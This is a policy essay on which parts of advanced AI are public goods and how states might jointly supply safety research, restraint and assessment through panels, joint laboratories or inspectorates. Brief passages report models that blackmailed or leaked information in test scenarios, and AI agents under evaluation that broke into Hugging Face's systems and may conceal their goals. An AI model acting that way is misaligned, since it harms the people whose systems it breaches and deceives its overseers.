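A public body is most useful for setting a goal when success is easy to recognise and no single contributor would pay for the work. Goals that change as people learn, such as the design of a protocol, are better left to those who do the technical work. Funding should come from several sources where possible, on terms that leave technical decisions to the community. Many groups can share production if the parts are separable, but they need a strong manager if the parts must fit together as closely as ITER's.

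Whoever controls something contributors need should enforce the rules. Research funders can withhold grants and maintainers can reject code, so neither needs a treaty to enforce its rules. When the contributors are states and the good is costly to supply, other states usually control what they need, such as access to markets. Many local projects can lower the cost of an agreement between those states, but they cannot impose its penalties.

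## Which parts of advanced AI are public goods

Advanced AI consists of many goods, and only some of them are public. A developer building a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) needs chips and engineers that nobody else can use at the same time. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and any number of people can use copies of them. Anyone who proposes to provide AI as a public good therefore has to say which part they mean.

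### Rivalry and excludability, part by part

| Part of AI | Does one user's use leave less for others? | Can the holder keep others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Skilled staff | Yes | Yes, though staff take knowledge with them when they leave | Private |
| Secret weights | No | Yes, until somebody leaks or steals them | Club |
| Released weights | No | No | Public, but running them takes private computing power |
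| Safety research | No | Only before publication | Public once published |
| Test methods | No, but published questions can wear out | Only before publication | Club or public |
| Incident reports | No | Yes, if only one company knows what happened | Club until published |
| Technical standards | No, and more users often make them more useful | Not if they are free to read and use | Public if open |
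| Absence of an AI catastrophe | No | No | Public |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies trained weights as non-rival and "excludable until leaked". Secret weights are a club good only until they leak or the developer chooses to publish them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that choosing how to release a model is an act of governance, and that the community around the model may have no say in it.

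Most people use AI through a company's website or app. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) calls language models "quasi-public goods", counting request limits and heavy traffic as rivalry, and prices and licences as exclusion. Classifying the weights and the chips separately seems clearer, because two customers can use the same weights without using them up, but they compete for the chips that run the model.

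The same distinction applies to released weights. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open models are impure public goods or club goods, because a frontier model is useless without computing power and energy. This is true of the model's benefits, which go mostly to people who can afford to run it. But nobody can stop a person who has the chips from using the weights, which matters a great deal if the model is dangerous.

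The idea behind a test for AI models is non-rival, but a particular set of questions loses its value if developers train their models on the answers. Publishing the method while keeping some questions private avoids this, but outsiders must then trust whoever holds the questions.

Incident reports resemble the early warning of SARS. A company that reports a failure may suffer embarrassment or lawsuits, while its competitors learn from the report for free.

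### Access or protection

In official Chinese usage, an international public good is mainly something that other countries should be able to use. The *People's Daily* article *人工智能应该是造福全人类的国际公共产品* (Wang, Yu and Liu, 2026) takes its title from President Xi Jinping's statement that AI should be an international public good for all humanity. Its examples are open models, training courses, a computing centre in Kuala Lumpur and an agricultural laboratory in Pakistan.

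In July 2026, Xi announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with 29 founding members. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered a weather-warning system to 30 countries.

China's offers are different kinds of goods by the economists' definition. Only one person can fill a training place, so it is a private good, even though China gives it away. A warning system for 30 chosen countries is closer to a club good. The open models, which Xinhua says users have downloaded more than 10 billion times, are public goods. All three may be valuable, but only the open models reach countries that China has not chosen to help.

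China has not promised to keep supplying open models. CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* notes that neither Xi's speech nor the announcement of WAICO explicitly committed it to doing so. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* mentions public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models, although the laboratories said they had felt no pressure to close theirs. China also has reasons to keep its models open. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that their popularity abroad strengthens China's bid to lead the drafting of international rules.

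*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) is about protection from accidents, misuse and other harm, and whether calling this protection a public good helps countries cooperate on it. The paper compares four statements from 2024, which disagree on what the good is.

| Statement | What it treats as the public good |
|---|---|
| Venice statement by Chinese and Western AI scientists | The safety of advanced AI, including ways to verify it |
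| Manhattan Declaration by AI researchers and policy experts | Scientific understanding of AI |
| *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a report released in Shanghai | The ability to govern AI |
| Report of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI | Knowledge, institutions and infrastructure for development |

The division between access and protection is not simply one between China and the West, since Chinese scientists signed the Venice statement and Xi's speech also called for AI to be secure and controllable. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led from Beijing and Cambridge, puts safety and equal access into one framework. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) uses the term "public good" more narrowly and considers whether AI can qualify as a "digital public good", a label with its own standard and registry.

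Widening access to AI and keeping it safe often fit together, because a country with no AI expertise can't test the systems it imports. The two aims conflict when wider access gives more people a dangerous ability. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* observes that WAICO treats safety and governance largely as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. That approach makes it easy to overlook cases where spreading a capability makes AI less safe.

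### Does safety need collective supply?

The usual argument is partly right at each step. It is that everyone benefits if there is no AI catastrophe, so a developer that pays for safety captures only part of the benefit and spends too little, and states should together supply the rest.

Much of what companies call safety is not a public good. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its customers' data, so the developer can recover the cost. Developers have less incentive to prevent harm to people who are not their customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of fake intimate images, which harm the victims but not the developer. It adds that companies have less reason to invest in preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

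Developers also have something to lose in a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy $20 trillion of wealth, including the whole value of a developer worth $1 trillion, and a $4 billion research programme would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth $20 billion to the world but only $1 billion to the developer, so the developer won't pay for the programme. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the programme would be worth $200 billion to the world but still only $1 billion to the developer, because the developer can't lose more than its own $1 trillion value.

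*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one company supplies an AI model to competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally makes those firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefits its safety work creates downstream. If that is right, the shortfall in safety investment is among the developers of the underlying models, who are also best placed to prevent a catastrophe.

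*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk is high enough, the leader eventually pauses out of self-interest. If the risk is low, both firms race. In between, either outcome is possible. Pausing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their internal models can do, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

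This is the best case for relying on private incentives, but the firms count only their own lost profits, so they may accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else.

Private incentives may also have changed since these arguments first appeared. The essay *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* claims that companies see much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety and security since an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That is plausible, but companies that become more interested in preventing incidents customers notice may not become more interested in preventing rarer and larger dangers.

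Developers also compete for a prize, so free riding is only part of the problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each laboratory gains from arriving first but bears only its share of the added risk. In the model, laboratories that race take 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a chance of about 4 percent under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

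Gan then removes the two causes of the excess risk in both possible orders and averages the results. The contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the excess risk, and the shared risk for the other 35 percent. If racing instead carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 44 percent. These figures don't measure real companies, because the inputs are assumed and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories race as fast as assumed. But they show why paying developers for the public benefits of safety might not be enough, since each would still want to win.

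### Where safety and capability overlap

Some safety research also makes models more useful, for example by making them follow instructions more reliably, so companies have a commercial reason to fund it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) therefore advises governments to focus their support for alignment research (work on getting models to behave as people intend) on work that reduces accidents or misuse.

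Some AI safety research also makes models more capable, an overlap that Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Incident response plans, access controls and tools that detect harmful content can be shared without making models much more capable. Research on alignment, reliability and supervising systems that outperform their supervisors is harder to separate from capability research. A state may refuse to share such work with a rival even if sharing it would make both safer.

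The overlap also affects how funders can measure progress. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran safety tests on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One test, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and say which were unsafe. Results depended heavily on the scoring method:

- When the score averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, it rose with performance on a general-knowledge test, with a rank correlation of 0.71.
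- When it counted only how many harmless records the model recognised, the correlation was 0.16.
- On the test's headline score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 real models.

A funder who rewarded the first score might pay mostly for general ability, which doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. In fictional scenarios that gave models an incentive to blackmail people or leak information, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The samples were small and the models are now old, so the exact numbers matter less than the fact that two "safety" measures can move in opposite directions.

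Safety research is most likely to be underfunded when it has little commercial use or when competitors can easily copy its results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this argument about exploratory research, which has high initial costs and benefits that spread to others. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument about inventions and proposes that laboratories release small versions of their models. Outside researchers could use these to develop safety methods, which the laboratories could then apply to their larger models.

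### One state, all states or the developers

Even when companies underfund research, a single state may have enough reason to pay for it alone. In the earlier example, a state that would suffer a quarter of the loss from a catastrophe would gain $5 billion from the $4 billion research programme, so it would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole programme. The leading AI states may therefore be what Olson called a privileged group. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that these states could supply safety while pursuing their own interests, for instance by enforcing standards.

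One state can fund safety research without anyone's cooperation, but acting alone works much less well for restraint. If one state slows its developers while another state's developers carry on, the first may lose its lead without removing the danger. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that leading states acting alone could make the AI race worse. The argument for collective supply is therefore strong for limits on dangerous development and weaker for safety research.

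Blomquist and colleagues also worry that calling safety a global public good would make it a shared responsibility and weaken the common view that the leading companies and states are responsible for the risks they create. They add that companies might invest less if everyone expected them to give away what they learned.

But a good can be public while the cost falls on a few, as when the tanker rules made shipowners pay for cleaner seas. A developer that avoids causing a disaster is refraining from harming others, which is different from donating to them.

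The worry is still reasonable as a prediction about politics, since a company could use the phrase to ask taxpayers to fund work it should pay for itself. Countries with little AI industry have the opposite concern, that safety rules will slow their development to contain risks created elsewhere. The UN climate convention dealt with a similar complaint through "common but differentiated responsibilities", which gives states a shared aim but unequal duties.

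### Which aggregation rules fit

Blomquist and colleagues find that some parts of AI safety fit the summation rule, others the weakest-link rule, and others the best-shot rule. The rule that fits each part can change as more actors gain dangerous capabilities.

Discovering safety methods is often a "better-shot" problem, in which the best method contributes most but others still help. If one safeguard stops 90 percent of dangerous requests and a second stops 90 percent of the rest, together they stop 99 percent. The problem is closer to "best-shot" when one method works so well that weaker ones add little. This might happen if one laboratory found a reliable way to detect deception in a model and the others could use it.

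Developers also have to adopt a method before it protects anyone. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that they are more likely to do so if the method adds little complexity and doesn't reduce capability much. Its method adds synthetic text to a model's training data and needs no new algorithms. As more developers become able to cause harm, discovering a method remains a best-shot problem, but more of the total risk depends on whether developers adopt it.

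Preventing a disaster that any one developer could cause looks like a weakest-link problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends on the more capable firm, so the other firm's restraint doesn't help while the leader is ahead of safety knowledge. But if several developers could each cause a disaster independently, the smallest effort does not settle everything. Let pᵢ be the probability that developer *i* causes one. Then:

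chance of no disaster = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

When all the probabilities are small, the chance of avoiding disaster is close to 1 minus their sum, so the risks nearly add up and every developer's care matters. When one developer is far more careless than the rest, it accounts for most of the risk. Suppose nine developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and a tenth has a 30 percent chance. The world avoids disaster 64 percent of the time. If the nine eliminated their risk entirely, that would rise only to 70 percent, but if the tenth became as careful as the others, it would rise to 90 percent. The problem is best described as weaker-link, and it gets closer to weakest-link as the differences in care between developers grow.

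The number of developers matters even if all of them are equally careful.

| Developers able to cause a disaster | Chance of no disaster if each has a 1% risk | Risk each must achieve to keep the total at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 30 | 74% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.03% |

These figures assume that the risks are independent. If all the developers relied on the same flawed safeguard, they might all fail in the same circumstances.

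The spread of capabilities also changes who the weakest link is. In smallpox eradication, the weakest link was a poor country that outside money could help. As long as only a few companies can build the most dangerous AI models, the weakest link is a rich company that has the means to be careful but may lack the incentive, so it needs rules more than aid. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, trail the leading models by only months, so the weakest link could soon be a small group with few resources. Technical help would then do more good, though it would not stop anyone who wanted to cause harm.

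The main objection to the weakest-link reading is that strong defences could limit the damage a careless developer does. For example, the leading developers could use their models to repair widely used software first. Protection against hacking might then be partly best-shot, provided users install the repairs. A single defender could probably do less about an engineered disease, because every country would need vaccines and protective equipment.

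Easing competitive pressure is closer to summation, because each laboratory that slows down gives the others a little less reason to hurry. In Gan's model, when one laboratory adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. A weighted sum may fit better, because the leader probably worries most about its nearest rival, and a laboratory far behind makes little difference by slowing down.

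Slowing down arguably also has a threshold, since laboratories might agree to it only if all their serious rivals do. This would make agreement easier, because each laboratory's participation would be essential. But each new competitor adds another laboratory whose consent the others need, and Gan finds that adding laboratories also makes each one less willing to accept delay.

The benefit of incident reports is roughly the sum of what each one contributes, although people learn less from the tenth report of the same fault than from the first. Once enough people use an open standard, others have reason to adopt it too, as happened with the internet protocols.

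### How free release can supply a public bad

A public bad is the harmful counterpart of a public good. One person's exposure to it does not reduce anyone else's, and nobody can practically escape it. Releasing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would create a public bad. The same non-rivalry and non-excludability that make open release so useful for a harmless model make it dangerous in this case.

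The aggregation rule is best-shot as well, since one release is enough to supply everyone. If ten developers each have such a model, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will release it. After that, the other developers can't prevent access by withholding their own models. Someone who stole secret weights and published them could have the same effect.

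Openness may still reduce a different danger. In Gan's model, if every laboratory immediately published its findings about capabilities, all would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the risk its research added. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late, leave out some research and reach foreign rivals. The model covers only AI systems that escape control, so it doesn't count the harm people might do with the published findings.

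Even safety research can have this problem. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because finer control over a model also helps malicious users. It recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of this risk. For the most sensitive methods, Blomquist and colleagues suggest selective disclosure or trusted intermediaries. This would keep the sensitive details a club good, and members would have to decide which developers to admit.

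## International provision of advanced AI and its safety

States could jointly build a frontier model, fund safety research, restrain AI development, or produce a shared scientific assessment of AI's abilities and risks. Many proposals combine these four goods, but each good requires something different from the states that join.

| What states would supply | How contributions combine | What members have to do | Closest precedent |
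|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | Threshold, since half a training run is useless | Keep paying for chips, power and staff | CERN and ITER |
| Safety research | Better-shot | Pay, and give researchers access to advanced models | CERN |
| Restraint in development | Weaker-link | Hold back their own developers and let others check | The Montreal Protocol |
| A scientific assessment | Best-shot, since one trusted report serves everyone | Nominate experts and share evidence | The UN's climate science panel |

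A scientific assessment should be the easiest of these to supply. It costs little, and no state has to give up an advantage, so it needs no penalties. One state could fund it alone, but other governments might not trust the result, so wide membership matters more for credibility than for funding.

Safety research also looks promising. Everyone could use the published findings, but a joint laboratory could reserve computing time and training for the countries that paid.

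A jointly built model could offer similar benefits, but it would not keep members in the project as a particle accelerator does. Members can use a finished accelerator for decades, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months, so they would repeatedly have to decide whether to pay for the next one.

Restraint is the hardest to provide, because one state's restraint achieves little while another state's developers carry on. An agreement would need penalties, monitoring and the membership of every state whose developers could cause a disaster.

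### Four institutions from 2023

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposed four institutions that correspond closely to these goods:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on the opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance. One precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.
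- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced models and give poorer countries access to them, much as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power, engineers and model access to do safety research on a large scale.

Ho and colleagues were unsure whether any of the four institutions would work. The climate panel's latest assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, but there was still little research on the risks of advanced AI. Agreeing on standards might take too long while the technology kept changing. To defend against dangerous AI, the Collaborative would probably need models powerful enough to be dangerous themselves.

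The Safety Project might pull researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, and those companies might refuse to share the models' weights. However, researchers can run many tests through the same interface that customers use. Studying a model's inner workings requires the weights, but not necessarily those of the newest model. A joint laboratory could do much of this work on open-weight models, without any company's permission.

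The Governance Organization could attract members by making access to advanced models or computing power conditional on joining. States could also refuse AI imports from countries that did not meet its standards, just as they close their airspace to flights from countries without international certification. These incentives resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and would work best on countries that buy AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated in the United States and China. Those two countries would therefore have less to lose by staying out.

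Only the Commission has a close counterpart today, a UN scientific panel. One of the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, helped write the 2023 paper.

### Several projects called "CERN for AI"

The most popular name for a joint laboratory is "CERN for AI", but people use it for very different projects. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 proposals and three existing projects under that name. Some supporters want a public alternative to commercial laboratories, while others want an institute that tests companies' models, more computing power for Europe, or a project in which many countries build frontier models together.

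Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, spoke in favour of a CERN for AI in January 2026. He has described its purpose as international coordination on safety research, and has also called for an AI equivalent of the IAEA. Someone who supports a "CERN for AI" therefore may not support a new laboratory that would compete with existing developers.

### The European blueprint

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a European CERN for AI. In *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets out a possible design for a laboratory that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and improve Europe's economy and security.

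According to Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, a "CERN for AI" laboratory would have needed about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, on no more than five linked campuses, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. The European Union's existing "AI factories", which are public computing centres, could each spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 such chips, or one-fortieth as many. The 2026 target date has passed, so competing now would require newer chips and probably more of them.

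The laboratory's budget is €30 billion to €35 billion for the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Most of the money would come from the European Union, national governments and private partners. Some would come later from licensing models and renting out spare computing power. AI chips last about four years on average. Replacing everything bought with the €25 billion every four years would cost more than €6 billion a year, although buildings and power connections last longer.

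Each member country would have one political representative on the governing board. Voting power would depend partly on each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, which is closer to Intelsat's rules than to CERN's. The board would appoint the executive director and approve important decisions about scaling up and releasing models, but would stay out of daily work. Two independent expert boards would advise it. One would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and publish some of its findings, and the other would focus on safety and security.

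Research would follow the model of ARPA, the US agency that funded the early internet. A programme director would have three months to refine an idea and five to seven years to pursue it, with few layers of management. At least a quarter of spending on computing and staff would go to fundamental research, such as understanding how models reach their answers.

Full members would include countries in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Partial members would pay less and see only the less sensitive work. The board could suspend or expel a member that passed technology to outsiders.

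The laboratory would publish many of its breakthroughs but license its more sensitive models to trusted companies, which would make those models club goods. The global public good would be mainly the published research. The rest of the case for the laboratory is about European competitiveness.

### Brundage's four steps

Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a more global version. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, wants a small but growing coalition of companies and countries to do four things, roughly in this order:

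1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. Speed up safety research, test one another's models and agree on a plan for making AI more capable safely.
3. Pool computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI well beyond human intelligence.
4. Share the benefits, for instance through remote access to the best model and open release of weaker ones.

The order matters because a coalition that pooled its capabilities first would create a very attractive target for thieves. Brundage would count the first step as a success only if nobody could remove a model's weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people.

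Brundage gives two practical reasons for merging the competing efforts. First, the best security and safety engineers currently each help only one company, which may not have the most capable model. Second, a single project that was far ahead could take more time over safety. This second benefit could be large, because the race to be first caused most of the excess risk in Gan's model, and a merger of all the leading laboratories would end that race. But if one serious competitor stayed outside, the merged project would have to keep racing.

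A merger could also concentrate power dangerously. To address this, Brundage proposes centralising the technology but spreading control over it. High-stakes decisions would need approval from a wide range of parties, and randomly chosen people might make some of them. Brundage is unsure how to handle military uses and says the whole idea has a low "policy readiness level".

### Money and speed

Companies can outspend any joint laboratory that governments have seriously discussed. In January 2025, Microsoft was planning to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year. The European blueprint's budget averages less than €12 billion a year, about 15 percent of that. Private budgets have grown a great deal since.

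Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the Chinese company DeepSeek made rapid progress with relatively few resources, so the richest developer will not necessarily win. They also argue that new research could change the field's direction. These are good arguments for a safety research laboratory, which doesn't need the world's largest computer, but they are less convincing for one that aims to match the most advanced AI systems, since its richer competitors can also copy cheaper methods.

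A new international organisation might also be set up too late. Petropoulos and colleagues would avoid the need for a treaty by setting up the laboratory under European Union law as a joint undertaking, a legal form for public-private research. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for supercomputers, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But an organisation can exist legally before it can do much. Their blueprint cites auditors who found that EuroHPC had managed to recruit only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36.

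### Secrecy

Unlike CERN, a frontier AI laboratory would have to keep its most dangerous results secret, and members might fear that their partners would leak or steal them.

The European blueprint handles this with different levels of access. Brundage would also divide technical secrets among teams so that one leak could not reveal the whole design, but worries that too much division would make it hard for outsiders to trust the project. Brundage therefore proposes keeping the weights secure, being open about who can change a model's behaviour and how the project makes decisions, and giving whistleblowers strong protection.

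That distinction seems right, but legitimacy and security still conflict. Each additional member with full access makes the project more legitimate but also gives spies another way in. Safety research has much less of this problem, because a laboratory can publish many of its safety methods without giving away a powerful model.

### Why the leaders might stay out

The leading state has the least reason to share, but Brundage thinks it could still gain from lower military costs, less exposure to attack and a say in how others use the technology. Companies might join to avoid stricter regulation or nationalisation.

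This could be enough in some cases. Suppose two states are racing for a prize worth 100, and the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning. The race carries a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe that would leave both with nothing. A joint project would cut that risk to 5 percent.

| Arrangement | Leader's expected gain | Rival's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 56 | 24 |
| Joint project with equal shares | 47.5 | 47.5 |
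| Joint project with 65 percent for the leader | 61.75 | 33.25 |

The leader would refuse equal shares, but both states would gain if the leader's share were between about 59 and 75 percent. Intelsat offered the United States a similar bargain. The proposals that treat all members equally are therefore the least likely to attract a leader.

The bargain also depends on how risky the two states believe the race is. If both put the risk at only 5 percent, no division of the prize makes both better off. A credible scientific assessment could therefore make a later agreement easier to reach. Even then, the leader would have to trust the rival not to run a secret project, and the rival would have to trust the leader to share the prize after winning it.

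### An inspectorate instead of a laboratory

Some AI safety advocates consider a CERN for AI a distraction because they think safety needs enforcement more than research. They argue that merging all the leading companies during a pause in development might make AI much safer but is politically unrealistic. The realistic version, in their view, is a new laboratory that lags behind the others and does little for safety. They therefore want governments to agree on "red lines", limits that no developer may cross, and then create an inspectorate like the IAEA.

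Some heads of AI companies support international oversight. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis have both called for a body like the IAEA, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that a worldwide treaty with enforcement mechanisms is imaginable.

A laboratory cannot stop others from building something dangerous, as critics rightly point out. But an inspectorate can replace a laboratory only if restraint is what states need most, because inspectors cannot discover how to make a model safe.

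Agreeing on limits before working out how to verify them is also risky. The Montreal Protocol introduced its trade restrictions together with its limits, although advocates of agreeing on limits first point out that a general convention on the ozone layer preceded it. The Kyoto Protocol had targets but no comparable penalty.

Another weakness of the nuclear comparison is that the leading powers in AI are the ones that most need inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open, while states without nuclear weapons accept full inspections, partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA also cannot make a state keep cooperating. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

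### Open global investment

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "open global investment" as an alternative to joint laboratories. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. No other country could hold more than some maximum, such as 20 percent. Placing data centres in several countries would give the host more to lose by breaking its promise.

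This model needs no new international organisation. It relies on property law, which already works fairly well, and today's AI industry roughly resembles the model. It is much more practical than a joint laboratory in terms of money and speed.

Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than a national project. If the United States nationalised AGI, 4.2 percent of the world's people would own all of it. Bostrom measures the inequality of ownership with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. The coefficient would be 0.96 for the national project, compared with an estimated 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide.

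Control could be much less equal than ownership. In Bostrom's illustration, different classes of shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes. If 1 percent of shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one each, that 1 percent would carry 91 percent of the votes.

Foreign shareholding might reduce the incentive to race, but probably not by enough. Suppose the rival in the earlier example would receive 20 percent of the leader's prize. Its expected gain would be about 35 if it kept racing, but only 19 if it dropped out and this reduced the risk of catastrophe to 5 percent. Bostrom likewise expects rivals to continue their own projects. Dividends are private goods in any case, so states would still have to supply restraint and much of the safety research by other means.

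### What exists in December 2026

| Initiative | Members | Money | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts from all regions | For assessments, not a laboratory | Publishes findings, but cannot compel companies or states |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN member states, with companies, academics and civil society taking part | For meetings | Discusses and summarises, without binding anyone |
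| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members, led by China | No set contributions in the reported terms | Promotes cooperation, with no reported power to inspect or penalise |
| EU gigafactories | The European Union and its partners | About €30 billion planned for seven | Supply computing power |
| US accord | The US government and six companies | Companies pay for their own teams and auditors | Voluntary commitments |

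The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025. In July 2026 the panel released a preliminary report on seven areas, from AI science to child safety (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Bengio warned at the time that there was no scientific guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also respond to events quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. On 21 September, the panel published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). According to the brief, basic security practices had been overlooked, but current training methods can also lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

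A later agreement would need that kind of shared assessment. But governments would have to accept it as both scientifically sound and politically fair, a balance that the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes as essential to the panel's authority.

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Child protection was a recurring theme in Geneva. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that including every country gives the Dialogue legitimacy but makes substantial agreement harder. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the United States was the only country to push back against the process. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected "centralized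 control and global governance" of AI.

China has put more effort into WAICO. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The original 29 signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO plans to focus on practical partnerships and on building skills and capacity in developing countries, which makes it closer to Ho and colleagues' Collaborative than to their Governance Organization.

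The European Union plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, as von der Leyen told European leaders in November (Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026). This is nearly as much as the whole budget of the proposed European laboratory, but computing power is only one of the things a joint research programme needs. Unless Europe reserves some of the capacity for safety research or open models, most of the benefit will go to whoever uses the chips.

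The US accord is unilateral provision, because one state arranged it with companies. President Trump and the companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards. The accord could make people in every country safer because it covers several of the leading developers, but it is voluntary and doesn't cover Chinese developers.

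The United States and China, the two leading states in AI, have at least discussed it directly. Fudan University researchers wrote that a meeting between Xi and Trump had brought AI into the countries' strategic dialogue without an immediate breakthrough. They think the meeting is important for developing a shared understanding of "bottom lines", which an agreement on restraint would have to start from.

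| Good | Conditions in place | Conditions missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | A standing panel with experts from all regions | A right to see companies' records, and US support for UN governance of AI |
| Safety research | Open-weight models to study | A joint budget and agreed access to the newest models |
| Frontier model | European money for computing | A single project, agreed shares, lasting funding and a reason for the leaders to join |
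| Restraint | Only two states have most of the computing power | An agreed limit, penalties, monitoring and a shared view of the risk |

### What verification would have to show

Restraint needs verification more than the other goods do, because a state can gain a great deal by cheating in secret. Inspectors would have to show that:

- no state was hiding a large data centre;
- the data centres that states had declared were not training models beyond the agreed limit;
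- the models that developers kept for internal use had the abilities the developers reported;
- the inspections did not expose trade or military secrets.

Chips are the easiest part to check because advanced AI needs large numbers of them and only a few companies supply them. As with the tanker rules, visible equipment is easier to regulate than hidden behaviour. But the same chips can train a new model or serve customers, so counting them is not enough. Brundage suggests adding location trackers and tamper-proof identifiers to chips. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring might let inspectors examine large training runs without learning confidential details.

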